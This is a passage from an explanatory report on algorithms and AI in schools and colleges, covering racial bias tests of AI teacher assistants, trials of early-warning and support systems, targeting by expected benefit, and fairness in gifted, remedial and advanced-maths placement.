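Google and MagicSchool said they could not reproduce the results. While it did more testing, Google nevertheless removed a shortcut in Google Classroom that prompted teachers to ask for behaviour strategies. MagicSchool said it already tells users not to enter students' names, and that it would work with Common Sense Media on detecting bias.

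The disagreement is hard to settle from three sample plans, and 50 runs per group can reliably reveal only large differences. If 60% of the plans for one group and 40% of those for the other recommended de-escalation, the 95% confidence interval for that 20-point gap would be about 1 to 39 points. A company that repeated the test, perhaps with an updated model, could easily get a different answer. The concern is still serious because Black students in the United States are already suspended at higher rates than White students.

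Individual teachers can't easily notice such a pattern. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI programmes, says the plans for Black-sounding names looked "pretty good" when he read them one at a time. He saw the differences only when he compared the whole sets. In *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, Knox (2026) points out that Oklahoma now requires an educator to review AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom. This review can catch bad plans, but a reviewer who sees only Lakeesha's acceptable plan can't tell that Annie would have received a slightly better one. Knox wants districts to run name-swapping tests before they buy a product, which would address this problem.

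These experiments show that some models respond to who the student is, but none of them followed real students, so they make harm to learning plausible without showing that it happens. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025), in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, reviewed 70 studies of language models in education and called the evidence on the models' risks fragmented. Companies have released newer models since these experiments, so a school would need to test the version it uses.

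### Adapting the help without lowering the goal

Good teachers treat students differently, so a change in feedback is not always a fault. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers to tell AI assistants about students' learning needs. Knowing a student's reading level can help a teacher decide how to explain something, but knowing the student's race doesn't help the teacher see what is wrong with a paragraph.

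Suppose a student writing about the Mars landform claims that it is natural but gives no evidence. A teacher might ask a confident writer which finding from the article best supports the claim. She might point a struggling writer to the right paragraph and ask him to choose one fact and explain how it helps his argument. Both students have to support the claim, but the struggling writer gets more help. If she instead praised his opinion and corrected his commas, he would not learn that his essay lacked evidence.

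A description of a student's level can also make feedback less accurate. A model that criticises an essay less because the writer usually gets low marks is acting much like Kelley's formula, which pulls a student's score towards the group average. That adjustment can reduce error when a test score is the only evidence. Here, though, the model has the whole essay, and whether the essay leaves a claim unsupported does not depend on who wrote it.

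The effects of lower demands can build up over time. Torney gives the example of software that always offers struggling readers an easier text. An easier version can help a student through a difficult lesson, but a student who reads nothing else all year gets no practice with grade-level texts. A low score on next year's test will then seem to confirm that he needed the easier texts.

Criticism doesn't have to discourage students either. In a small experiment that David Yeager and colleagues published in 2014, teachers gave all the seventh-graders critical comments on an essay. Some students also got a note explaining that the teacher had high expectations and knew they could meet them. Among Black students, about 70% of those who got the note chose to revise their essays, compared with 17% of those who didn't. The sample was too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

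Common Sense Media advises against using AI for behaviour plans or individualised education programmes, the legal documents that set out support for American students with disabilities. Both require information from many sources over a long period, which a teacher can't put into a short prompt. For ordinary feedback, a teacher could ask the AI for comments on an essay before describing the student, identify the main weakness, and only then ask for help explaining it at the right level.

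## Whether support triggered by a low score helps

A risk score estimates how likely a student is to fail, but the value of tutoring depends on how much it would lower that chance. A school that tutors the students with the highest risk scores is assuming that they have the most to gain, which may not be true.

### Risk and expected benefit

Suppose a school has one tutoring place left and two students who could take it.

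| | Chance of failing without tutoring | Chance of failing with tutoring | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Carla | 50% | 35% | 15 points |

The school would choose Ben if it ranked students by their risk of failing, and Carla if it ranked them by how much tutoring would help. Giving 100 tutoring places to students like Ben would prevent 2 failures, while giving them to students like Carla would prevent 15. Ben may be just as willing to learn, but if he works nights to help pay the rent, an extra hour of maths does little about the reason he is failing.

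The expected benefit of support is the difference it would make to a student's outcome:

expected benefit = chance of failing without support − chance of failing with support

A school can see how a student does with support or without it, but not both. A developer can therefore check a prediction that a student will fail against the student's actual result, but can't check a prediction that support will help that student.

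If nobody in the records received support, the data contain no information about its effect. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) describes a tool for this situation. A university can use it to compare rules for contacting students who have stopped using the course website, but it has to assume how much the support, such as a phone call, reduces dropout. The results therefore can't show whether phone calls actually reduce dropout.

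Records of students who did get support can be misleading too, because staff tend to help the students they worry about most. Suppose 60 of 100 tutored students failed, compared with 30 of 100 untutored ones. Tutoring looks harmful, but it prevented 10 failures if 70 of the tutored students would have failed without it. An analyst can adjust for the grades and absences that teachers saw, but not for what they noticed but didn't record.

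A randomised trial avoids both this problem and the false gains from regression to the mean, because it assigns support at random.

### Trials in high schools

*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) compared 37,671 students in their first or second year at 73 high schools in three Midwestern states. Researchers randomly assigned 37 of the schools to start using the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System in 2014–15, while the other 36 carried on as usual.

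| Share of students who | With the system | Usual practice | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Had a grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Received a suspension | 9% | 9% | No |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

In a school of 1,000 students, that would mean 40 fewer who were chronically absent and 50 fewer who failed a course. Perdomo and colleagues mention only the fall in chronic absence when they summarise this trial, though the fall in course failure was slightly larger.

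It is unclear how the system achieved this. Only 2 schools carried out the full process at a moderate or high level, and 8 gave up during the year, according to REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*. Faria and colleagues found that schools with the system reviewed their data no more often than schools without it and offered no more types of support. The schools with the system were more likely to have a team responsible for at-risk students, which may have been enough to make some difference.

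*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) tested a more hands-on approach in 41 high schools in one state. Schools in the programme got a half-time staff member to run it. The plan, described in the Institute of Education Sciences' *Getting Students to the Finish Line*, was for a team of teachers and counsellors to meet every two weeks to discuss ninth-graders with warning signs and follow up on earlier decisions.

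The programme had no significant effect on the two main outcomes, attendance and the share of course credits students earned, but chronic absence fell. Mac Iver and colleagues think the comparison schools were already doing much the same things, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

Chronic absence can fall while average attendance hardly changes, because students count as chronically absent only once they miss a set number of days, which is 18 in a 180-day school year. If 40 students in a school of 1,000 missed 17 days instead of 18, chronic absence would fall by 4 percentage points, as much as in the Midwestern trial, but average attendance would rise by only about 0.02 points. The trial's fall in chronic absence is therefore weaker evidence of a change in students' lives than it first appears.

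Education Week reported in 2024 on a more recent study of a warning system in one large, unnamed district. The system improved attendance, but not among low-income students, and only after students had already become chronically absent. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief on the study, argues that schools can't solve the problem alone. A call home may help a family that hadn't noticed the absences but do nothing for one without reliable transport.

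None of these results shows that warning systems raise graduation rates. The Wisconsin study followed students to graduation, but its estimated gain of about 5 percentage points could have been due to chance.

### Emails and phone calls at universities

Universities have run more trials, with weaker results. In *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, Plak and colleagues (2022) used a randomised experiment at a large Dutch university to test a system that identified at-risk students for counsellors. The system made accurate predictions but did not reduce first-year dropout or improve students' results. They suggest that counsellors may also need feedback they can act on and advice about what to do.

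The British charity TASO commissioned trials at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam universities. Both universities randomly divided students their software had flagged into two groups, according to TASO's *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions*. One group got an email about support, and the other was also due a phone call. Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit* reports that engagement with university systems afterwards was almost identical in the two groups. The calls seem to have added little to the emails, but the trials don't show whether the emails helped.

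TASO's *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026) reports three more trials, all of messages directing students to wellbeing services.

| University | Students | What the trial compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Anglia | 3,631 | A 100-word email with a 700-word one | No difference in attendance |
| Northumbria | 13,122 | Emails based on a wellbeing survey or on analytics with no email | No difference in students seeking support |
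| Staffordshire | 2,277 | App notifications with none | No significant difference in attendance or logins |

At East Anglia, 28% of flagged students clicked to confirm that they had read the short email, compared with 8% for the long one, but this higher rate did not lead to higher attendance.

One reason may be that the support offered does not match the student's problem. Northumbria identified 3,093 students as at risk, either because they reported poor wellbeing in a survey or because the software predicted that they might leave, but only 261 met both definitions. Most students the software flagged had not reported poor wellbeing, which the wellbeing services were there to treat. A student at East Anglia who had spoken to a wellbeing adviser said the call was little help because "my struggles were long-term academic challenges".

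An Australian trial tested support of different intensities but was too small to show clearly whether it helped. *Post-trial review report* (Ho, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Curtin University flagged 901 of 1,800 business students and divided them into four groups of about 225. The pass rate was 89% without extra support, 90% with light or medium support and 91% with intensive support. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point gain runs from about −3.5 to 7.5 points. There was also little room for improvement, since most flagged students passed without extra support. The researchers could not measure several other outcomes because the data were late and unreliable.

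Sustained contact with a person looks more promising than an automated message. In a large randomised trial in Chicago's public schools, a programme in which mentors monitored students' attendance reduced absences in grades 5 to 7 by about four days. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) cites a study by Hall and others in which coaching prompted by predictions helped community college students stay enrolled. It also notes that large randomised trials are still uncommon in higher education. If an automatic email has no effect, that is little evidence about whether coaching would help.

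### Extra reading help for first-graders

Support can also set students back. Many American elementary schools use an approach called response to intervention, in which they test every child's reading and give extra help to children who score low. All children get ordinary reading lessons (Tier 1). Those somewhat behind also join a small group (Tier 2), and those far behind get more intensive help (Tier 3).

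*Evaluation of Response to Intervention Practices for Elementary School Reading* (Balu, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) covered 146 schools that had used this approach for at least three years. It used a regression discontinuity design to compare children who scored just below their school's cut-off for extra help with those who scored just above it.

| Grade and test | Effect of assignment to extra help | p-value |
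|---|---|---|
| Grade 1, overall reading | −0.17 SD | 0.002 |
| Grade 1, reading words quickly | −0.11 SD | 0.057 |
| Grade 2, reading words quickly | +0.10 SD | 0.084 |
| Grade 3, state reading test | −0.01 SD | 0.823 |

The first-graders whom schools assigned to extra help learned about a tenth of a year less than they would have without it. The estimated effect on overall reading was negative in 81 of 119 schools and positive in 38. It was statistically significant in only 15 of the 81 and 4 of the 38.

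Balu and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, none of which they tested. Schools may have picked out children who did not need help, the help may not have suited children near the cut-off, or it may have fitted badly with ordinary lessons. Measurement error makes the first explanation likely, because a child just below the cut-off may have had a bad day. But unnecessary help does harm only if it makes the child miss something useful. About two-thirds of the schools gave at least some of the help during the main reading lesson, so a child who could already sound out words may have practised doing so while her classmates read a story.

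The study does not show that the approach as a whole fails. It did not estimate the effect on children far below the cut-off, who may gain a lot, and Balu and colleagues warn against concluding that intensive help is wrong for them. Fletcher (2015) notes in *Evaluation of RTI Practices for Elementary School Reading* that schools reported their own practices. Douglas and Lynn Fuchs, who helped develop the approach, later argued that many of these schools had not carried it out as intended. In 45% of the schools, some children reading at or above grade level also got extra help, which makes the comparison less clear.

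Those criticisms matter more to researchers asking whether the approach can work than to a school setting its cut-off. Earlier studies found that small reading groups can help young children, but most had fewer than 100 students, and researchers closely controlled the teaching. Balu and colleagues studied what experienced schools did on their own. Their result is a good reason for such a school not to raise its first-grade cut-off to include more children without first checking what those children would miss.

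### Choosing students by expected benefit

A large enough trial can also show who gains most. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied this using a trial of text and email reminders at the City University of New York. American students must renew their federal financial aid applications every year. In 2017 the university sent extra reminders to a random half of 25,167 community college students. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43%.

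Athey and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the university could have reminded only half the students. They ranked students with models trained on other students in the trial and compared the results of those who had and had not received reminders.

| Half of students to remind | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
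| A random half | A half |
| Those with the largest benefit according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Those with the largest benefit according to a simpler model | About 75% |

Reminding the students at highest risk would have been worse than choosing students at random. Many of them were probably so far from applying that a text message would not have made a difference. Some had already left college, and reminders had a smaller effect on students who were no longer enrolled.

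A causal forest is a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits students into groups with similar records, looking for splits where the effect of the reminder differs most. The simpler model starts with each student's chance of applying without a reminder and assumes that the reminder adds the same amount, β, to everyone's log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). With β = 0.25, for example:

- a 5% chance of applying rises to 6.3%
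- a 50% chance rises to 56.2%
- a 90% chance rises to 92.0%

The model therefore favours students in the middle. Its shape is an assumption, but Athey and colleagues got the 75% figure by checking the resulting choices against what students in the trial did.

The result may not apply to other kinds of support. A reminder suits a student who was about to apply and forgot, whereas a mentor might most help a student who had given up. Even with reminders, the university has little need to choose who gets them, because texts are cheap and Athey and colleagues found no evidence that they discouraged anyone from applying.

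Estimates of benefit are also much noisier than estimates of risk. In a trial of 10,000 students where half get support and about half fail, the average effect has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. For a group of 100 students within that trial, the margin is about 20 points. A small group, such as recent immigrants at one college, could benefit greatly from a programme without the trial detecting it. Software that reduces this noise by pulling small groups' estimates towards the average would base the estimate for those students mostly on other students' results.

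Even in this large trial, the causal forest exaggerated how much the benefit differed between students. When it predicted that one group would gain 10 points more than another, the real difference was typically between 5.5 and 8 points, depending on the year and the data. This is regression to the mean, which affects estimates of benefit as well as test scores.

### When the worst-off students gain least

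Many people would still want to help Ben before Carla because he is in more trouble. That is a reasonable moral view that better statistics can't refute. Athey and colleagues note that researchers studying aid to poor countries face a similar choice between targeting "impact" and targeting "deprivation".

But a school that gives priority to its worst-off students still needs to know how much its support helps them. Tutoring lowers Carla's risk by 15 points and Ben's by 2, so the school should choose Ben only if it values each point off his risk more than 7.5 times as much as a point off hers. If tutoring lowered Ben's risk by 10 points, the threshold would be 1.5 times.

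A student may also benefit little because the support doesn't suit them. Suppose tutoring costs $500 a place, while a $2,000 package would let Ben give up his night job and lower his risk from 90% to 60%. That is 7.5 percentage points for every $500, still less than Carla gains from tutoring, but the school would now need to value his gains only twice as highly as hers to justify choosing him. If the school ranked students by benefit without looking for better support, it would pass over Ben because it had offered him the wrong kind.

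This can happen to whole groups. Software trained on data from the district where the warning system did not improve low-income students' attendance could learn to send help to their better-off classmates instead. It might be accurate that the system did not help low-income students on average, but some of them would have responded to a call, and others might have come to school if the district had arranged a bus.

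Talk by Students' *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in an AI-Based Student Intervention System* (2026), an essay from a Finnish university of applied sciences, proposes a partial remedy. It describes software that learns by trial and error which support to give, and warns that such software tends to favour students who need little help to pass. The proposed version loses points for neglecting disabled students or those from deprived areas. It did well in a simulation, but simulated students respond as the programmer assumes they will, so a college would still need to test it with real students.

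### Students just below a pass mark

Schools were choosing which students to help by expected benefit long before they had software to do it. In 2005, the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings described a Texas elementary school under pressure to raise the share of students who passed the state reading test. Teachers sorted children into those they considered safe, close to passing or hopeless. The children close to passing, known as "bubble kids", got most of the extra help. Teachers also gave priority to children whose scores would count towards the school's rating.

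Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found a similar pattern across Chicago in 2010. They studied the No Child Left Behind Act, which judged schools by the share of students who reached a proficiency standard, and an earlier local reform. After both, scores rose for students in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. Different students gained when the standard changed, which suggests that teachers were shifting their attention to students who were close to meeting it.

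The teachers were responding to how the state measured success. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and tutoring adds 5 points to anyone's score. Students who start at 30, 57 and 75 would all learn the same amount, but only the one at 57 would improve the school's pass rate. Software that ranked students by how much tutoring raised their chance of passing would also put the student at 57 first, and would do so more consistently than a teacher could.

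A yes-or-no outcome makes sense for financial aid, because a student who almost applies gets no money. But a child whose reading score rises from 30 to 35 can read more than she could before, and a school that counts only passes will record no benefit from her tutoring.

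## Choosing students for enrichment and remedial classes

Tutoring usually adds an hour or two to a student's week, but placement in a gifted programme or a remedial class determines what the student learns for a year or more. Mistakes are also hard to notice, because a child who never enters the advanced class cannot show that she would have done well in it.

### Losing qualified students at a high cut-off

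Suppose a district with 10,000 students wants to offer enrichment to the 500 with the highest true scores. It picks the top 5% on a test with a reliability of 0.9. If scores follow a bell curve, the district selects about 370 of the 500 and misses the other 130, or 26%. Another 130 students get in through good luck.

The loss is large because half of the qualified students (the top 5%) have true scores within about 0.3 standard deviations of the cut-off, which is roughly the size of the test's typical error.

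Many schools also miss qualified students before the test, because they test only children whom a teacher or parent has nominated. If teachers and parents nominate 60% of the qualified students, and nomination is unrelated to luck on the test, the district will find 0.6 × 0.74 = 44% of them and miss 56%.

A second test can help or hurt, depending on how the school combines the scores. *Effect of Local Norms on Racial and Ethnic Representation in Gifted Education* (Peters, Rambo-Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "and", "or" and "mean" rules. The table shows each rule applied to the same district, with two equally reliable tests.

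| Rule | Students admitted | Qualified students missed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% on one test | 500 | 26% |
| Top 5% on both tests | 320 | 42% |
| Top 5% on the average of the two | 500 | 19% |
| Top 5% on either test | 680 | 11% |

Requiring a high score on both tests excludes qualified students who have a bad day on just one of them. Accepting a high score on either test misses the fewest qualified students, but the district has to pay for 180 more places.

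### Testing every child in a Florida district

A large Florida district discovered that its nomination process was missing gifted children. State law required an IQ of at least 130 for gifted status, or 116 for children who were learning English or qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Even with the lower threshold, only 28% of the district's gifted third-graders in the early 2000s were Black or Hispanic, compared with 60% of all its students. Thirteen schools had no gifted third-graders.

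In 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a non-verbal reasoning test, which took less than an hour in the classroom. Children who scored at least 130, or 115 if the lower IQ threshold applied to them, could then take a full IQ test with a psychologist. Parents and teachers could still nominate children, and the IQ thresholds did not change.

Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, compared the two cohorts before universal screening with the two after it. The share of third-graders in the gifted programme rose from 3.3% to 5.5%. After allowing for an existing upward trend, they attribute 1.5 percentage points of the rise (roughly 570 extra children across the two later cohorts) to screening.

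| | Children the old system would have found | Newly identified children |
|---|---|---|
| White | 61% | 8% |
| Black | 12% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 16% | 46% |
| Free or reduced-price lunches | 20% | 67% |
| Parents speak English | 74% | 29% |

Among children who qualified under the lower threshold, the newly identified had an average IQ of about 124, the same as those whom adults had already been nominating. A fifth of the newly identified children scored 130 or more and would have met the higher threshold. But their state test scores were lower than those of the nominated children, which suggests that adults had been judging ability by schoolwork. Card and Giuliano also describe girls as under-nominated, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

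The new system still left out some qualified children. Because the screening cut-offs were about as high as the IQ thresholds, a child whom nobody nominated had to score well on both the screening test and the IQ test, as under the "both" rule above. A lower screening cut-off would have missed fewer children. Among third-graders eligible for the lower threshold, 6.4% had a qualifying IQ on record but only 4.3% were in the programme, possibly because the final decision also depended on a checklist and the views of parents and teachers.

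The district cut its funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended screening in 2010, amid financial pressure after the recession. By 2011 the gifted share had fallen back to its 2004–05 level, which suggests that adults had not become better at spotting these children in the meantime.

Nominations may not be the main obstacle everywhere. Dixson, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *The (Conference) Room Where it Happens*, found that Black, Hispanic and low-income students were 1.3 to 5.4 times more likely to be identified as gifted than Asian American or higher-income students with similar test scores and teacher ratings, but were still underrepresented. Earlier research that Peters and colleagues cite had found that these students were less likely to be identified than others at the same level of achievement. Where schools already treat students with similar scores alike, or favour disadvantaged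 students, testing everyone will not remove a gap that comes from the scores.

### Comparing students within their own school

That gap is widest among the highest scorers. On the 2017 national maths test for fourth-graders, 2% of African American students and 24% of Asian American students reached the advanced level. Any high national cut-off will therefore select very unequal shares of each group.

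Peters and colleagues examined the alternative of selecting the top students in each school. They used ten years of third-grade scores from ten states, including 3.3 million in maths, and worked out who would qualify under different rules. The table shows each group's share of the selected students divided by its share of all students, so 1 means proportional representation.

| Maths, top 5% | National cut-off | Cut-off within each school | Either cut-off |
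|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Hispanic | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| White | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.21 |
| Asian American | 3.39 | 2.15 | 2.70 |

Within-school cut-offs would have raised the number of selected African American students from about 2,300 to 9,100. The method works because American schools are so segregated. If every school had the same mix of students as the country, choosing the top 5% in each would leave the gap roughly the same.

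The main objection to comparing students within each school is that the score needed for admission differs between schools. Suppose two schools average 40 and 60 on a test, each with a standard deviation of 10. The top 5% starts at about 56 in the first school and 76 in the second, so a student who scores 60 in the first school gets enrichment, while a student who scores 75 in the second doesn't get it.

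Peters and colleagues reply that schools should provide enrichment for students whose ordinary lessons are too easy, and that how easy the lessons are depends on a student's classmates. The student with 60 is far ahead of a class that averages 40, while the one with 75 probably has many classmates near her level. This argument works well for a class that each school designs for its own students, but it is weaker for a district-wide programme with one syllabus, where a student who has not covered the earlier material may struggle even if she was far ahead of her classmates.

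Under the "either" rule, no student who meets the national standard loses a place. The rule would have selected about 9,900 African American students, even more than within-school cut-offs alone, but it would have needed about 45% more places than the national cut-off.

These figures show who would be admitted, but they don't measure whether those students would benefit. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) cites two studies in which entering gifted classes did not change students' test scores, and two others in which it made students more likely to take advanced courses and go to college. The benefit may therefore depend on whether the programme leads to harder courses later.

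### Remedial classes for students who did not need them

Many American colleges use short placement tests to decide which new students must take remedial courses in maths or English. Students pay for these courses but earn no credit towards a degree.

Scott-Clayton, Crosta and Belfield (2012), in *Improving the Targeting of Treatment*, studied two of the most common tests, COMPASS, which ACT has since discontinued, and ACCUPLACER. Each part took less than 30 minutes on average, and as few as eight questions could determine a student's COMPASS algebra score. The data came from a city system of six community colleges and a state system of 50.

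Researchers counted two kinds of severe mistake: sending students to a remedial class when they would have earned at least a B in the college-level course, and admitting students to that course when they would have failed it. The tests led to one of these mistakes for about a quarter of students in maths and a third in English. In the city system, about 24% of the students sent to remedial maths and 36% of those sent to remedial English could have earned a B without the remedial class.

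Using high school records instead would have prevented 4 to 8 severe mistakes per 100 students in most of the samples, without changing the number of students sent to remedial classes. A grade average reflects years of work in many courses, so it depends less on luck than a half-hour test does and gives more evidence of effort.

The change would have sent fewer women and more men to remedial classes. In the city system, Black students' share of places in college-level English would have fallen from 31% to 15%, while Asian students' share would have risen from 8% to 23%. Combining grades with test scores reduced these shifts but did not remove them. Scott-Clayton and colleagues point out that a college could avoid raising any group's remedial rate by using high school records and lowering the cut-off.

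In the city system, placing students by their high school records could have cut the share in remedial English from nearly 80% to 35%, with almost no change in the success rate in the college-level course. If the college had used only the test, it would have made the fewest severe mistakes by admitting virtually everyone to that course.

Colleges may keep their cut-offs high because lecturers see the students who fail but can't see which students in remedial classes would have earned a B. Remedial courses can also be cheaper to teach. All these estimates assume that patterns among students who passed the test also hold for those who failed it, which only an experiment could check.

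### An algorithm in seven New York colleges

Bergman and colleagues ran a study with 12,526 new students at seven community colleges between 2016 and 2018. For each college and subject, they used past students' records to build a formula that predicted a new student's chance of earning at least a C in the college-level course. The formulas mostly combined placement test scores with high school grades, and some added other information, such as the years since the student left school. None of the formulas used race or sex.

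Lecturers then chose the cut-off, using forecasts of how many students each option would admit and how many would pass. In one illustrative forecast, the existing English test admitted 40% of students, of whom 60% passed. The formula could admit 75% with the same pass rate by accepting everyone with at least a 45% chance of passing, because most of them would be well above that minimum. The colleges generally chose cut-offs that kept their pass rates steady.

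The researchers randomly assigned each student to the formula or the usual test, and neither students nor lecturers knew which one had decided the placement.

| Effect of the formula in the first term | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in the college-level course | +6.6 points | +32 points |
| Enrolled in it | +2.6 points | +13.6 points |
| Passed it | +1.9 points | +7 points |

Pass rates barely changed, although many more students took the courses. Students whom only the formula would have admitted passed at rates 10 to 12 points higher than those whom only the test would have admitted.

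The formula gave more students in almost every group access to college-level courses, though the effect for men in maths was unclear. In English, Black students gained more than White students. In maths, women gained more than men, and Hispanic students gained less than White students.

At one college, nearly every student would have entered the college-level course under at least one of the two placement methods. Bergman and colleagues could therefore see how almost all kinds of students performed in that course, and compare the placement of students who were equally likely to pass.

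| Shortfall in college-level placement among equally qualified students | Test | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Black students compared with White, maths | 15 points | 6 points |
| Hispanic students compared with White, maths | 14 points | 1 to 2 points* |
| Women compared with men, maths | 13 points | 2 points* |
| Black students compared with White, English | 21 points | less than 1 point* |
| Hispanic students compared with White, English | 13 points | 0 |

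*Not statistically significant.

Better prediction explains only part of this improvement, because gaps between groups also shrink when a rule admits nearly everyone. In English, prediction was poor even with good data. A model trained only on students whom the test had admitted had an average squared error of 0.39 at this college. Predicting the average pass rate for every student would have given an error of at most 0.25. A model trained on all kinds of students had an error of 0.23, which is hardly better.

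Bergman and colleagues also estimated how much students would benefit from each placement. They used students for whom the two methods disagreed, because chance had decided which course those students entered. Only about 10% in maths and 6% in English would have earned more credits by starting in a remedial course. We can infer little from this about students whom both methods classed as unprepared, but for the others, the remedial course itself seems to have been the problem.

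### Four and a half years later

Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, followed nearly the same students for nine terms. Most of the average gains faded. Students placed by the formula were still about 2 percentage points more likely to have completed college-level English, but there was no lasting gain in maths and no overall effect on degrees.

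Those averages include many students whose placement was the same under both methods. The effects were much larger for students whose placement depended on the method.

| Effect of the formula after nine terms | Completed college-level maths | Completed college-level English |
|---|---|---|
| Students it moved up | +8 points | +7 points |
| Students it moved down | −5 points | −7 points |

Students whom the formula moved up in either subject also earned about three more college credits, while those it moved down in English earned about four fewer. The formula correctly predicted that the students it moved down were less likely to pass, but remedial classes left them further behind.

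The fairer placements gave more students a chance at the course, but Kopko and colleagues found that the gaps in course completion by race, sex and income did not narrow.

### Wake County's route to algebra

Wake County, North Carolina, used students' test scores to widen access to advanced maths in its middle schools. In 2009–10 only 30% of its eighth-graders took Algebra I, the usual first step towards calculus, and Black, Hispanic and low-income students were underrepresented among them. From 2010 the district used all of a student's earlier state test scores to predict their chance of passing the state algebra test, and recommended the accelerated track for every student with at least a 70% chance. About 80% of students qualified.

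The share of middle-school students in accelerated maths rose from 40% to nearly 70% within two years. Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues found in *Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* (2015) that placement came to depend more on academic skill and less on income and race. Among students with equal skills, the income gap fell to a third of its earlier size and the racial gap disappeared. Large overall gaps remained because low-income, Black and Hispanic students were more likely to fall below the 70% cutoff.

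*Objective course placement and college readiness* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) later compared students just above and below that line, who were at about the 20th percentile in the district. Acceleration had no clear effect on their test scores, and they mostly earned Cs and Ds in the harder courses. Each year, about a third of the students still on the accelerated track left it. But the policy led around one in seven to stay long enough to take Precalculus by eleventh grade, and the share planning to attend a four-year college rose by more than 20 percentage points.

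The gains went mainly to girls and to students from better-off families. Acceleration raised Precalculus enrolment by over 30 points for girls and over 40 points for students who were not low-income, but had almost no effect on enrolment for boys or low-income students. The rule removed a barrier to entering the class, but low-income students may have needed more help to stay in it.

### Making the harder class the default

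The programmes in Florida, New York and Wake County each applied the same rule to every student, so a child's chances depended less on whether an adult thought to nominate her. They also used more than one piece of evidence. Florida kept nominations alongside its screening test, the New York colleges added school grades to test scores, and Wake County used several years of tests.

Most students whose placement changed moved into harder work. The New York results suggest that colleges should have gone further and used the formula only to move students up. A student would enter the college-level course if either the test or the formula supported it, as under the "either" rule for gifted programmes. More students might fail at the first attempt, but the students whom the formula moved down in the trial would probably have done better without that move.

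Some states now make advanced maths the default for high scorers. A 2018 North Carolina law requires schools to place middle-school students who reach the highest level on the state maths test in an advanced course the following year, unless a parent agrees in writing to leave the child out. A 2023 Texas law automatically enrols sixth-graders in advanced maths if they scored in the top 40% on the fifth-grade test, and lets parents opt out. High-scoring students in these states therefore get a place even if their parents don't know the advanced track exists.

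Dee and Huffaker (2026) cite three studies, including the one from Wake County, in which using test scores to assign students to advanced courses, or to encourage them to enrol, helped them go further in education. Automatic enrolment based on one test still misses students who had a bad day, so schools should also let teachers and parents nominate students who fall short of the cut-off. Nominations would then be a way to add students to the advanced class, rather than a requirement for taking the test.

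## Correcting the model or its outputs

If an audit finds that a model misses more students in one group than in another, the developer can change the data the model learns from or the way it learns. The school can also change what it does with the scores.

| When | Example | Data needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Give some past students more weight | Past students' records, outcomes and groups | The training data and the ability to retrain |
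| During training | Add a penalty for group differences | The same | The training code |
| After training | Set separate cut-offs or recalibrate by group | Past students' scores, outcomes and groups, and current students' scores and groups | The scores only |

### Reweighting past students

Reweighting makes some past students count for more than others when the developer fits the model. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, describe a rule that Kamiran and Calders published in 2012:

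weight = share of all students with the student's outcome / share of the student's group with that outcome

Groups A and B from the audit example have 1,000 students each. In group A, 300 students drop out, compared with 100 in group B, so the overall dropout rate is 20%.

| | Weight | Students | Students after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, dropped out | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 | 300 | 200 |
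| Group A, graduated | 0.80 / 0.70 = 1.14 | 700 | 800 |
| Group B, dropped out | 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.00 | 100 | 200 |
| Group B, graduated | 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89 | 900 | 800 |

In the weighted data, group membership by itself no longer predicts dropout. The developer then trains the model as usual, and the school doesn't need to know a current student's group to use it.

If the difference in dropout rates is real, reweighting tends to make risk scores too low in Group A and too high in Group B. It makes more sense when the recorded outcomes are unfair, for example because a grader was too harsh on one group. Even then, reweighting can't identify which students the grader wrongly failed.

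### Penalising group differences

Training normally looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A developer can add a second term:

total loss = prediction error + λ × difference between groups

The difference might be a gap in average predicted risk or in an error rate, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose one model has an error of 0.150 and a gap of 0.20, while another has an error of 0.160 and a gap of 0.05. With λ at 0, training selects the first. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.170 and 0.165, so it selects the second. Whoever chooses λ has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

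*Balancing Act*, the study of a high-school statistics course, describes a model of this kind that Hu and Rangwala built in 2020 with ten years of data from George Mason University. Their penalty depended on how much a student's predicted risk changed when they altered the student's recorded group. The model reduced bias and stayed relatively accurate.

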